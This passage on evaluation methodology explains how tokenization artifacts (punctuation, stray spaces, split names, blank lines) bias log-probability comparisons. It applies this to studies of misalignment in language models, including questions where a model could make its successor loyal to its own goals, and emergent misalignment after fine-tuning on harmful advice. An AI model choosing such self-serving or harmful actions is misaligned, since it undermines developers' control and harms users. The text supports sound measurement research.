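A full stop at the end of an option adds a factor to its score. In the earlier clerk example, " I deleted it" scored −4.200 nats and " I kept it" scored −5.339. Suppose the probability of a full stop is 0.30 after the honest option and 0.50 after the dishonest one.

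| Options that end in a full stop | Honest | Dishonest | Margin in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | −4.200 | −5.339 | 1.14 |
| Both | −5.404 | −6.032 | 0.63 |
| Only the honest one | −5.404 | −5.339 | −0.07 |
| Only the dishonest one | −4.200 | −6.032 | 1.83 |

If only one option ends with a full stop, the margin compares a whole answer with the beginning of an answer, so one missing character can reverse the result. Giving both options the same punctuation avoids this. The margins with and without full stops still differ, because without full stops both options are only the beginnings of answers.

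Punctuation can also merge into longer tokens. When GPT-2 completes the proverb about the one-eyed man in the example from Vieira and colleagues, it writes the final full stop and the closing quotation mark as one token. An option that ended with only the full stop would score very low, for the same reason as " processin". The evaluator can include the quotation mark in every option, or add up the probabilities of all tokens that begin with a full stop, although that sum would also include an ellipsis, which may mean that the answer isn't over.

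## When tokenization artifacts cancel in a comparison

A tokenization artifact distorts a measured disposition only if it affects the two sides of a comparison differently. An option's measured score has two parts:

s(c) = t(c) + a(c)

Here s(c) is the log-probability that the evaluator computes for candidate c, and t(c) is the log-probability that its text would have if the way the tokenizer cuts it made no difference. The rest, a(c), is the artifact. Subtracting the same equation for candidate d gives

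measured margin = margin over text + a(c) − a(d)

If a bad token boundary lowers the log-probability of both options by 6 nats, the margin between them is still correct, but if it lowers one by 6 nats and the other by 6.5, the margin is off by half a nat.

Part of the artifact is scoring error, such as a forced token break or missing tokenizations, which better calculation can remove. The rest comes from the model, which learns to give split words less probability. Summing over tokenizations doesn't correct this, because the probabilities being summed are already too low.

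### Two options after one prompt

When two options share a prompt, any effect that depends only on the prompt cancels in the comparison. The probabilities of any opening words they share cancel too. Suppose a prompt ends with "he said: ", including a stray space, and the evaluator separately encodes the options "I deleted it" and "I kept it". The token "I" is very improbable after a lone space, but both scores include the same factor for it, so the loss cancels exactly. The later tokens also follow this unusual sequence, but it is the same for both options, so the distortions are probably similar.

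"Yes" and "No" share no tokens, so the stray space can affect them differently. In the proverb example from Vieira and colleagues, the space reversed the ranking of two continuations. A forced break within a token penalizes only the option that would have merged with the prompt. An artifact inside one option, from a rare name or an extra token, cancels only if the other option has an equal one.

An artifact that multiplies two options' probabilities by the same factor cancels in the margin between their log probabilities, but not in the difference between their probabilities. For example, if an artifact halves probabilities of 0.40 and 0.20 to 0.20 and 0.10, the margin stays at 0.69 nats, but the difference in probability falls from 0.20 to 0.10.

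### Two checkpoints of one model

Researchers often compare a model before and after some training to see whether its disposition changed. Both checkpoints usually have the same tokenizer, so the evaluator scores exactly the same tokens in each. It is tempting to conclude that the artifacts cancel, but

change in measured margin = change in margin over text + change in [a(c) − a(d)]

The last term is zero only if training leaves the difference between the two artifacts unchanged. Identical tokens don't guarantee this, because each artifact also depends on the probabilities the model gives those tokens.

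*Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* measured how one artifact changes during pretraining. When a byte-pair tokenizer's vocabulary reaches its size limit, the last strings to get their own token are similar to the first ones left out, which the tokenizer splits in two. The researchers trained models from scratch and compared the log-probabilities of strings on either side of this cutoff. In a model with 57 million parameters and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, strings with their own token averaged −7.72 nats and split strings averaged −10.60. Splitting a string therefore lowered its log-probability by 2.88 nats, making it about 17 times less probable.

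This penalty changed during training. An untrained model gives all 32,000 tokens about the same probability, so each extra token in an option lowers its log-probability by about 10.4 nats. The penalty fell sharply in the first 2,000 of 50,000 training steps and then slowly grew again, although a perfect model would have none. A comparison of two pretraining checkpoints could therefore show a shift in preference towards the option with fewer tokens when only the penalty had grown. The penalty was around 1 nat in the largest of these models, which had 850 million parameters, so the figures may not carry over to much larger models.

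Post-training can also change the artifact. *Broken Tokens?* gave models prompts split into single characters. The base versions of OLMo 2 and Llama 3.1 wrote mostly nonsense, with at most 32% of their words on a list of common English words. Post-trained versions did better, and much of the improvement appeared after the first stage of post-training, supervised training on instructions and responses. The paper suggests that both kinds of model read the odd tokens as misspellings, which a base model imitates and a post-trained model doesn't. A stray space or a forced break also puts unusual tokens in the prompt, so it could affect a base model more than its post-trained version. However, splitting a whole prompt into characters is much more drastic, and the study judged written output, not the scores of fixed options.

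The four pairs of base and instruction-tuned models that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues ran on MMLU allow a more direct test. If the effect of the space cancelled between checkpoints, the measured change in accuracy would be the same under both space conventions. These are the changes from the base model to the instruction-tuned one, in percentage points:

| Model | Separate space | Joined space |
|---|---|---|
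| Llama 3.1 8B | +5.81 | +4.80 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | +6.15 | +5.96 |
| Gemma 3 4B | +1.18 | −0.18 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | −0.47 | −0.23 |

The effect of the space nearly cancels for Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral. For Gemma, instruction tuning appears to help slightly under one convention and hurt slightly under the other, but the study doesn't test whether these changes are significant. The effect on Gemma's confidence is much larger. Instruction tuning raises its calibration error by 12.9 points with the separate space and 18.6 with the joined one.

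Training on text in the test's own format is particularly risky. Suppose a test asks "Did the clerk delete the file? Answer: ", with a stray space at the end, and the honest answer is "Yes". The base model has rarely seen "Yes" or "No" after a lone space. The developers then train it on thousands of unrelated questions with the same stray space, so it learns to expect answers there.

| | Before training | After training |
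|---|---|---|
| Margin of "Yes" over text | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Artifact in "Yes" | −6.8 | −0.2 |
| Artifact in "No" | −6.0 | −0.2 |
| Measured margin of "Yes" | −0.3 | 0.5 |

The training appears to have made a dishonest model honest, but the margin over text never changed. The model only learned the format.

Learning a format can also make every option more probable. *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (2025) describes training Mistral-7B, a base model, on 6,615 multiple-choice questions with their correct answers. The correct answers became more likely per character, but the model did not sharply separate them from the most likely wrong answers, and its accuracy improved only modestly. One plausible reason is that the model mainly learned what an answer looks like. An increase in probability that both options share cancels in the margin between them, so margins are safer than a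 single option's probability for comparing checkpoints.

### Two models with different tokenizers

There is even less reason to expect cancellation between models with different tokenizers, because the same option can be one token in one model and three in another. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, checked nearly half a million first names from Florida's voter register against the tokenizers of 12 language models. Of these names, 23,095 were a single token in at least one tokenizer, but only 4,052 were a single token in all 12. The count for each tokenizer ranged from 4,998 for DeepSeek's to 20,020 for that of Aya, a multilingual model family. A test comparing how two models treat the same names would therefore often compare a name that is one token in one model with the same name split into several tokens in the other.

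The size of an artifact also varies between models. In *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias*, the penalty for splitting a string was smaller with a vocabulary of 8,000 tokens than with 32,000 or 128,000, and smaller in models with 340 or 850 million parameters than in the one with 57 million. When *Broken Tokens?* split prompts at random, the instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B kept 92% of its multiple-choice accuracy and the instruction-tuned OLMo 2 7B kept 71%. *Are you going to finish that?* notes that DeepSeek-V3's developers randomly split some tokens made of several punctuation marks during training, to make the model less sensitive to prompts that end inside such a token. They published no test of this step alone, but if it works, the same bad boundary would affect DeepSeek-V3 less than a model trained without it.

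Some models split text the same way. The 12 tokenizers had only eight distinct patterns of which names got a single token. Two models with the same tokenizer are like two checkpoints of one model, with identical tokens but possibly different artifacts. If the tokenizers differ, the evaluator can limit the comparison to options that both split in the same places. This removes the most obvious differences but may also remove the rare words and names that the test was about.

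### An average over many items

A test usually has hundreds of items, and averaging their margins reduces some artifacts but not others. Each item's artifact is the sum of a systematic part that is the same for all items and a random part that varies around zero. With n independent items, the random part of the average shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. If the random part has a standard deviation of 1 nat for each item, it contributes about 0.05 nats of error to the average of 400 items. Averaging does not reduce the systematic part.

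Even a purely random artifact can distort the share of items on which a model gives the honest option the higher probability. Suppose the margins over text are normally distributed with a mean of 0.5 nats and a standard deviation of 0.5. The honest option then has the higher probability on 84% of items. Adding a random artifact with a standard deviation of 1 nat leaves the expected mean at 0.5 but lowers the share to 67%, because the errors move more items from above zero to below it than the other way. An evaluator who reports only the share would underestimate the disposition.

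An artifact is systematic when the options on one side of a test tend to use different kinds of words from those on the other. Dishonest answers might contain more invented names, for example, or refusals might be longer than compliant replies. This can happen unintentionally, as with first names. Among 7,469 common names, Nayeem and Rafiei found that 47.2% of those associated with white people were a single token in at least one tokenizer, compared with 17.6% of those associated with Black people. After adjusting for frequency and length, the odds of being a single token were still only 0.42 times as high for names associated with Black people as for those associated with white people. Adding more names to a test that compares the two groups would make the average more precise but wouldn't remove the difference in tokenization. *Nichelle and Nancy* (2023) studies how a name's number of tokens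 and its demographic associations each relate to a model's treatment of it.

Repeating the same options also prevents errors from averaging out. *Tokenization Matters* (Ovalle, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2023) used 93,600 sentence templates to test whether models use a person's stated pronouns. Standard tokenizers keep "him" and "her" whole but split the less common "xem" into x·em and "faer" into fa·er. The same few pronouns recur across the templates, so the artifact of each split recurs too. Giving the rarer pronouns their own tokens and fine-tuning the models raised the share of correct pronouns to as much as 58.4%, compared with 14.1% after fine-tuning with the standard tokens. The splits therefore seem to explain a good part of the models' difficulty, in addition to the pronouns' rarity.

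When every item has the same two answers, the artifact can cancel if each answer is the honest one for half the items. Suppose tokenization raises the log-probability of "Yes" by 0.3 nats relative to "No". The artifact then adds 0.3 nats to the honest answer's margin when that answer is "Yes" and subtracts 0.3 when it is "No". The average margin is correct if the artifact is the same for both kinds of question. This balancing also cancels any general tendency to answer yes.

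### A systematic artifact of 0.3 nats

Suppose that every dishonest option in a test contains a word that the tokenizer splits, and that this lowers its score by 0.3 nats. All the figures here are invented. The artifact adds 0.3 to the honest margin, so it multiplies the odds of the honest option by 1.35. The table gives the honest option's probability if the model had to choose one of the two:

| True margin | Honest option, true | Measured margin | Honest option, measured |
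|---|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | 27% | −0.7 | 33% |
| −0.3 | 43% | 0.0 | 50% |
| −0.2 | 45% | 0.1 | 52% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 0.3 | 57% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.8 | 69% |
| 3.5 | 97.1% | 3.8 | 97.8% |

A model with no preference appears to prefer honesty. A model with a true margin of −0.2 prefers the dishonest option but appears to prefer the honest one. The artifact can't reverse the preference when the true margin is positive or below −0.3. It still changes the estimated strength of the preference, and its effect on the probability falls below one percentage point only when the true margin is about 3.5 nats or more in either direction.

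An evaluator usually doesn't know which option the artifact favors. If the artifact shifts the margin by at most 0.3 nats in either direction, a measured margin of 0.8 means the true margin is between 0.5 and 1.1, so the measured sign is correct. If the measured margin is 0.2, the true margin could be anywhere from −0.1 to 0.5, so the sign could be wrong.

Averaging over many items can make a wrong conclusion look certain. Suppose the test has 400 items whose true margins have a mean of −0.1 and a standard deviation of 1. The model then prefers the honest option on about 184 items, or 46%. The artifact raises the mean to 0.2 and the number of honest preferences to about 232, or 58%. The standard error of the mean is 0.05, so the measured mean is four standard errors above zero and would be significant by any ordinary test. With 10,000 items, it would be 20 standard errors above zero, even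 though the true mean is negative.

### Checking a comparison

No single check covers all the artifacts, but an evaluator can run the following six on an ordinary test:

1. **Compare joint and separate encodings.** If the tokens differ for either option, the evaluator should rewrite the item or score the joined text. A comparison of two models needs this check for both tokenizers, because a boundary that is safe in one can be unsafe in the other.

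2. **Run both space conventions.** The joined space should give the main result. A large change in the margins under the separate space shows that the model is sensitive to the boundary. For two checkpoints, the evaluator should check whether the change between them is similar under both conventions, as it was for Llama 3.1 70B but not for Gemma 3 4B.

3. **Report the sum and the mean per byte.** If both favor the same option, its length probably didn't decide the result. For single-token options, the sum is enough.

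4. **Estimate the marginal probability on a sample.** Summing over tokenizations is slow, but a few dozen items can show whether it matters. Chirkova and colleagues released code for this that works with many openly available models. They also resampled their estimates to get a confidence interval. The evaluator needs an estimate for both options, and the sample should include the items with the rarest words. Cao and Rimell found that the gap tends to be larger where the tokenizer is less certain how to split the text, and suggest drawing more samples there.

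5. **Include control pairs.** A control pair consists of two options that mean the same thing but have different numbers of tokens, such as two wordings of the same confession. Its true margin should be close to zero, so the average margin over many such pairs estimates the systematic artifact. The words have to be equally common, or the controls will measure rarity instead.

6. **Count the items that change sign.** For each check, the evaluator should report how many items changed their preferred option, and in which direction.

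Of these checks, only control pairs can detect the penalty a model has learned for split words, because the others compare different ways of scoring the same model. The name pairs that Nayeem and Rafiei built are a good template. They matched 200 names that are a single token in three models, such as Emily, with 200 that take two or three tokens in all three, such as Emilee. The names in each pair were associated with the same gender and the same racial or ethnic group, and were similar in frequency, length and spelling. They used half the pairs to set up the measurement and the other half to test it. But they couldn't observe how often each name had appeared in the models' training data, so they don't claim that tokenization alone caused the remaining differences. Control pairs for a test of dispositions have the same limitation.

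The controls are especially useful for comparing checkpoints, because they test whether the artifact stayed the same. Suppose the honest margin falls from 0.5 to 0.3 nats during training, and the dishonest options have more tokens. If the controls' margin in favor of the option with fewer tokens falls from 0.3 to 0.1 over the same period, a change in the artifact can account for the whole drop in the honest margin. If the controls' margin stays at 0.3, the drop is more likely to be a real change in disposition.

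The direction of the sign changes helps identify the type of artifact. If 48 of 400 items change sign and all move towards the honest option, as in the 0.3-nat example, the artifact is systematic and the average margin is biased. If 24 move each way, the artifact is probably closer to random. The average may then be fairly accurate, but the preferred option on any single item with a margin near zero is unreliable.

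## Measured effects in tests of values, bias and misalignment

Tests of dispositions measure, for example, whether a model prefers misaligned actions to aligned ones, harmful advice to sound advice, or a cheap flight to a fast one. Some tests compare the probabilities of letter labels, and others compare the probabilities of whole written answers. If adding a blank line to the prompt can change a model's result by as much as two models differ, that difference is weak evidence that the models have different dispositions.

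### Misaligned and aligned options in base models

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether a base model favours misaligned behaviour more when its training data contains many descriptions of misbehaving AI systems. They trained several versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model, varying only the text about AI. One version was trained on ordinary web text, and another on web text with most discussion of AI filtered out. Others were trained on ordinary web text plus about 1% synthetic documents, which showed AI systems behaving badly for some versions and well for others.

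Each of the test's 4,174 questions describes a situation and offers two actions, one aligned and one misaligned. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or to the model's own. The prompt begins "You are an artificial intelligence (AI)", lists the actions as (A) and (B), and ends with "Answer: (".

Ending the prompt with an opening bracket avoids the choice between "A" and " A", because the letter directly follows a bracket in both the list and the answer. This works only if the tokenizer keeps the bracket and the letter in separate tokens. The baseline model comes from *Deep Ignorance* (2025), an earlier project on filtering pretraining data, which used the GPT-NeoX tokenizer. Tokenizers of that type normally separate letters from punctuation, so the boundary is probably safe. With a tokenizer that had a token for "(A",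 the same prompt would end partway through that token.

The bracket also signals that a letter comes next, and base models need such signals. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) compares 120 pairs of base and post-trained models. When a prompt ended with a pattern to complete in JSON, a structured data format, the base models assigned about 90% of the probability to the tokens for the possible decisions. With unstructured endings, that share fell below 10%.

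Tice and colleagues took the letter with the highest log-probability as the model's answer to a related set of personality questions. They probably used the same rule for the misalignment questions, where they report the share of cases in which a model selects the misaligned action.

### Why each question has eight prompts

Tice and colleagues found that some prompts made the models strongly favour one position in the list of options. They therefore wrote four versions of the prompt and ran each with the options in both orders, for a total of eight prompts per question. The versions differ in the position and wording of the instruction to answer with a letter, and in whether the list has the heading "Options:". In the main text, they also mention replacing "Answer:" with "Response:", but the four base-model prompts in the appendix all end with "Answer: (".

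Asking each question with the answers in both orders cancels a constant preference for one letter in an average margin, just as balancing "Yes" and "No" answers does. It does not cancel that preference in a rate. A model that picks the same letter in both orders picks the misaligned action once, so its rate on that question is 50% whatever its disposition. A strong preference for one letter therefore pulls the overall rate towards 50%.

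For most prompts, the models chose the first option between 40% and 60% of the time. A model that picks the first option in both orders on 20% of the questions, and has no position preference on the others, would choose the first option 60% of the time. If its misalignment rate on the other questions is 43.4%, the measured rate is 44.7%, only slightly too high. If the rate on the other questions is zero, the measured rate is 10%.

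The same arithmetic limits how often position could have decided the answers when the misalignment rate is low. The model trained on extra documents about well-behaved AI systems chose the misaligned action 9.2% of the time on one set of questions. Each question on which position decided both answers contributes a rate of 50% to the average, so at most 18.4% of the questions can have been of this kind.

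Averaging over the eight prompts does not remove the effects of features they all share, such as the bracket at the end, the letter labels, the opening sentence and the wording of the two actions. The standard errors measure the spread among the prompts, so an artifact that affected all of them equally would not make the errors larger. The errors also exclude variation between training runs, because pretraining was too expensive to repeat with different random seeds.

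### How large the differences are

The synthetic documents cover the situations in 2,671 questions, which Claude Opus 4.5 wrote from articles and similar sources. The other 1,503 questions come from textbooks and have no matching documents. These are the misalignment rates, in percent, with standard errors of 2 points or less:

| Training data | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
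| Ordinary web text | 44.7 | 39.6 |
| Web text with most AI discussion removed | 30.9 | 21.7 |
| Extra documents about misaligned AI | 50.8 | 40.1 |
| The same, only in the last stage of training | 73.5 | 67.9 |
| Extra documents about aligned AI | 9.2 | 5.9 |
| The same, only in the last stage of training | 0.9 | 0.6 |

Adding documents about aligned AI throughout training lowered the rate on the article questions by 35.5 points. For rough comparison, the largest change in accuracy that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found from moving a space was 11.7 points, on TruthfulQA. Tokenization is unlikely to explain the drop, because all versions answered the same prompts and had a similar chance to learn the format from multiple-choice questions late in training. The rate fell almost as much on the textbook questions.

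The rise from 44.7% to 50.8% with documents about misaligned AI is weaker evidence. A model that couldn't connect the letters to the actions would score 50% averaged over both answer orders, so a rise to about 50% could mean more misalignment or a less consistent preference. The rate on the textbook questions hardly changed. The 73.5% rate with documents added only in the last stage is more convincing because it is far above what guessing would give.

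A model's score on the personality questions can move towards chance without a change in its disposition. Each question has four options, two of which express the trait, so random answers score 50% on average. The model trained on filtered text scored higher on negative traits such as psychopathy than the one trained on unfiltered text. Tice and colleagues attribute this to the filtered model's poor grasp of how an AI system should behave, which moves its scores closer to chance.

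Changing the instructions can matter as much as changing the training data. Tice and colleagues also tested Llama 2 7B, which chose the misaligned action on 44.1% of the article questions when the prompt contained only instructions on how to answer, and on 18.8% when they added the system prompt "You are a helpful, honest, and harmless AI assistant". The added sentence asks for different behaviour, so the drop isn't an artifact, but it shows that a misalignment rate describes a model together with its prompt.

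### Controlling for drift after fine-tuning

*Alignment Forecasting* (2026) studies whether a language model can predict from a training dataset whether fine-tuning on it will make another model misaligned. Its benchmark has 200 four-option questions for each failure mode, such as deception or power-seeking. The researchers randomise which letter marks the misaligned option and sample 20 answers per question.

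Randomising the letters removes the effect of a letter preference only on average. Suppose a model always answers "A" and each question has four options, with the misaligned option's letter chosen independently at random. The expected misalignment rate is 25%, but with 200 questions the actual rate would typically differ from that by about 3 percentage points. Running each question in every order, as Tice and colleagues do with two options, removes this error.

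The benchmark also controls for changes that any fine-tuning can cause. Some models drift on these questions even after training on neutral questions and answers, so the researchers measure this drift for each model and attribute a shift to the training data's content only if the shift is larger than the drift. This helps when comparing checkpoints, because a tokenization artifact that changed after any fine-tuning would also appear in the neutral runs. The control wouldn't detect an artifact that changed only after training on the harmful dataset.

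### Margins between written answers

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad example, such as insecure code, can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. They usually measure it by having another model judge the fine-tuned model's free-form answers. Two studies also compare the probabilities the model assigns to fixed answers.

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, uses Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Each test prompt has one answer that a judge rated misaligned and one of similar length that it rated aligned. The margin is

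M = average of log P(misaligned answer | prompt) − average of log P(aligned answer | prompt)

M rises when the misaligned answers become more probable relative to the aligned ones. Each log-probability is a sum over the answer's tokens, which favors short answers, and matching the lengths removes most of that advantage. In some experiments, Nadaf also reports the average for the misaligned answers separately, because M can rise when the aligned answers become less probable for unrelated reasons.

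Nadaf gives three reasons for relying on the margin:

- **Coarse judging.** The judge's alignment scores fell on only about ten values, so a rate based on a cutoff mostly counts how often the judge gave one particular score.
- **No separation.** The judged rates didn't distinguish models trained on insecure code from models trained on a control dataset, which presents the same code as material for a security course.
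- **Gradients.** The margin changes smoothly with the model's weights, so a researcher can calculate how a single training step would affect it. A judged rate doesn't allow this.

Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports. They divide each answer's log-probability by its number of tokens:

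S = mean log-probability per token of the misaligned answer − the same mean for the aligned answer

The researchers report ΔS, the change in S from the starting model, which they call "Base" although it is instruction-tuned. The test has 69 prompts, each with a fixed pair of answers. The medical model wrote all the answers, which the researchers acknowledge may bias the comparison.

Dividing by length or matching lengths keeps a uniform rise in token log-probabilities from changing the margin between two answers. Suppose fine-tuning raises the log-probability of every token by 0.1 nats, perhaps because the model has learned the style of the answers. If the misaligned answer has 50 tokens and the aligned one has 100, the misaligned answer's summed log-probability minus the aligned one's falls by 5 nats, although the model's preference between the two meanings hasn't changed. The margin between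 mean log-probabilities stays the same, as does the margin between sums when the answers have equal lengths.

The mean per token is harder to interpret, however. For two answers of 100 tokens each, a ΔS of 0.29 corresponds to a change of 29 nats in the margin between their summed log-probabilities. Predictable later tokens also raise an answer's mean, a weakness that Michaelov and Arnett observed with verb forms.

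Within each study, the starting model and its fine-tuned versions should split the answers into the same tokens, since they share a tokenizer. In another experiment, Nadaf had the model read the same response after two system prompts, one describing a reckless speaker and the other a cautious one. Nadaf used a hash of the token numbers (a short fingerprint that changes if any token changes) to confirm that the response had the same tokens both times. Evaluators could add this check to almost any comparison.

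### How far the margins agreed with judged answers

Nadaf calculated how the first step of fine-tuning on each dataset would change the margin. The step on insecure code raised the margin more than the step on the educational version did in 69% of 75 groups of prompts. The difference was consistent but small, about 7% of the rise that both datasets shared.

Judging the models' free answers gave a different result. Of 400 answers from each model, none from the starting model were misaligned, compared with 1.8% to 5.2% from the models trained on insecure code and 4.5% to 8.0% from those trained on the educational version. This order is the reverse of what was expected, though the rates are low and the ranges overlap.

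The margin isn't clearly the better of the two measures. A training step on harmless conversations also raised it, and that step was more closely aligned with the direction that raises the margin than the step on insecure code was. The weight changes in three published models that are broadly misaligned raised the margin 5 to 7 times less than the first step on insecure code did. A rise in the margin is therefore poor evidence of misalignment by itself. The paired comparison is more informative because the code is the same in both datasets and only its framing differs.

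Haseeb and Tahir found that the margin and the judged answers agreed on the direction of the change but not on its size:

| | Medical | Finance | Sports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned free answers | 26.8% | 34.5% | 27.3% |
| ΔS on 50 pairs | 0.448 | 0.470 | 0.412 |
| ΔS on 10 other pairs | 0.290 | 0.296 | 0.290 |

The fine-tuned models became more misaligned on every measure, and the finance model is highest in each row. But its judged rate is more than 7 points above the others, while its lead on the ten pairs is only 0.006 nats per token. The free answers came from a different set of 168 prompts, which may partly explain why the two leads differ so much. Haseeb and Tahir note that the margin doesn't directly estimate how often a model writes misaligned answers.

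They also replaced the outputs of selected attention heads, which are components that move information between positions in the text, with those of the starting model. On nine prompts, they measured free answers after replacing five heads and margins after replacing the three heads that all the fine-tuned models shared:

| | Medical | Finance | Sports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned answers before | 38.9% | 50.7% | 41.7% |
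| Misaligned answers after replacing five heads | 22.9% | 12.5% | 11.1% |
| S before | −0.009 | 0.013 | −0.022 |
| S after replacing three heads | −0.066 | −0.107 | −0.122 |

Both measures fell most for the finance model and least for the medical one. This is only modest evidence that the measures agree, because three models would fall into the same order by chance one time in six and the interventions weren't identical. The sign of S was a poor predictor of what the models wrote. Before any replacement, S slightly favored the aligned answers in the fixed pairs for the medical and sports models, but around 40% of the answers those models wrote were misaligned.

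### Blank lines and invisible characters

Market researchers have begun to use language models as simulated customers. *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference* (Mohammadi, 2024) measures how much the models' answers depend on how a question is written. The current version of this working paper tests newer models. In the main example, the model chooses by letter between a five-hour flight for $200 (A) and a two-hour flight for $350 (B). The score is the margin of "A" over "B".

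Mohammadi inserted blank lines or zero-width spaces after the question, without changing a word. A zero-width space is an invisible character that marks where a line may break. These are some of the results for the cheaper flight:

| Model | Insertion | Probability | Change in margin (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Glimmer | four zero-width spaces | 0.438 to 0.531 | +0.37 |
| Muse Glimmer | five zero-width spaces | 0.438 to 0.500 | +0.25 |
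| Gemma 4 12B | five blank lines | 0.915 to 0.593 | −2.00 |

As the number of added line breaks varied from 0 to 200, Gemma 4 12B's probability of choosing the cheaper flight ranged from 0.469 to 0.967, a difference of 3.50 nats in log-odds. Gemma 4 31B never gave the cheaper flight a probability above 0.001, but its log-odds still varied by 5.19 nats. A study that recorded only the chosen flight would have missed the shift in the 31B model. Repeating the same prompt wouldn't reveal it either, because the probabilities change only when the prompt does.

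Mohammadi also made small edits in every combination and included a change in the price of flight A for comparison. The Shapley value of an edit is its average effect on the margin over all the orders in which the edits could be added. The table gives the typical size of the effect (the median absolute value over 16 versions of the flight question), in nats:

| Edit | Qwen 3.8 27B | Muse Glimmer | Gemma 4 31B | Gemma 4 12B |
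|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space after the question mark | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Blank line after the question | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| Two spaces after each label's colon | 0.39 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Parentheses around the answer letters | 0.06 | 0.33 | 0.04 | 0.27 |
| "Flight" changed to "Option" in the labels | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.20 |
| $150 change in the price of flight A | 3.88 | 1.51 | 9.42 | 9.74 |

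A single formatting edit typically matters much less than the price. But for Qwen and Muse Glimmer, ten wording and formatting edits together received more credit than the price change on half of the questions. All four models still responded to the products, choosing a flight with a probability above 0.9 when it was better on one attribute and no worse on the other.

Qwen's margin for the same prompt changed by up to 0.25 nats depending on which other prompts the program processed at the same time, so some of its small differences may not come from the prompt. The other three models didn't have this problem.

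The share of probability on the two letters, which the margin does not measure, also varied. For Gemma 4 12B, it was nearly 100% on a typical prompt but only 5.4% on one of the 48 original prompts.

These effects can change the conclusion of a test for bias. People tend to find a price more attractive when a seller writes "only $200". Adding "only" raised Muse Glimmer's probability of choosing the cheaper flight from 0.438 to 0.531 with the original wording. Mohammadi then added the word to 1,024 slightly different versions of the question. It raised the probability in 347 of them, lowered it in 429 and made no difference in 248. A researcher who tested just the original wording would have reported a human-like bias that most of the other versions don't support.

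### Separating tokenization from format

Mohammadi mostly measures general sensitivity to prompt format. Changing "Flight" to "Option" or inserting an invisible character changes the text, so even a model that read one character at a time would receive a different prompt. A tokenization artifact is only the part of the score that depends on how the same text is split into tokens. The models also answered in a chat format, which largely avoids forced token breaks.

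Many tokenizers merge runs of line breaks into longer tokens, so adding a blank line can replace one token with a different one instead of adding another copy of the same token. This could help explain why the probability moves unevenly as the number of blank lines grows. Mohammadi's audit can't show whether a model's architecture, training data or tokenizer is responsible.

An evaluator could separate the two by testing the model on the same text twice, once with the five line breaks as the tokenizer encodes them and once with them as five separate tokens. Any difference between the two margins would come from tokenization, but it would probably overstate the effect in normal use because the tokenizer would never produce the second sequence itself.

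None of the studies by Mohammadi, Tice and colleagues, Nadaf, or Haseeb and Tahir was designed to compare two tokenizations of the same text. Two earlier studies come closer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared two tokenizations by moving the space before the answer, but they measured accuracy and calibration. Those results can't be converted into a shift in disposition, because a question about values has no correct answer. Ovalle and colleagues changed how a tokenizer splits pronouns and measured a kind of bias, but they also fine-tuned the models with the new tokens. Their result therefore concerns what a model learns from its tokens, not how an evaluator's scoring choices distort a preference the model already has.

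Some earlier work on opinion surveys tokenized the space before the answer letter separately from the letter. A simple way to test the effect of this scoring choice would be to rerun such a survey with the space and letter joined in one token. The text would stay the same, and the results would show how much the model's measured opinions change.
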